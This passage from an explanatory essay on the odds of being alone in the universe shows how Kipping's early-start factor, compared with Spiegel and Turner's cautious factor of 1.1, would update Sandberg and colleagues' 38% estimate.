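Because the ranges are explicit, other people can also correct them when new evidence appears. Sandberg and colleagues gave life's early start little weight, as selection effects weaken it. Their curve assigns half the probability to fewer than one origin per planet, roughly slow life, and half to fast life. If an early start is 13 times as likely when life is fast, as Kipping later calculated, the slow half keeps its weight of 0.5 and the fast half grows to 6.5. Nearly all the cases in which we are alone in the observable universe belong to the slow half,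 so their probability falls from 38% to about

0.38 / (0.5 + 6.5) ≈ 5%.

With Spiegel and Turner's cautious factor of 1.1, the probability would fall only to 36%. Even the lower figure depends on planets elsewhere being like the early Earth. Sandberg and colleagues count almost any rocky planet at the right distance from its star as habitable, while Kipping's odds apply only to planets that share whatever conditions started life here.
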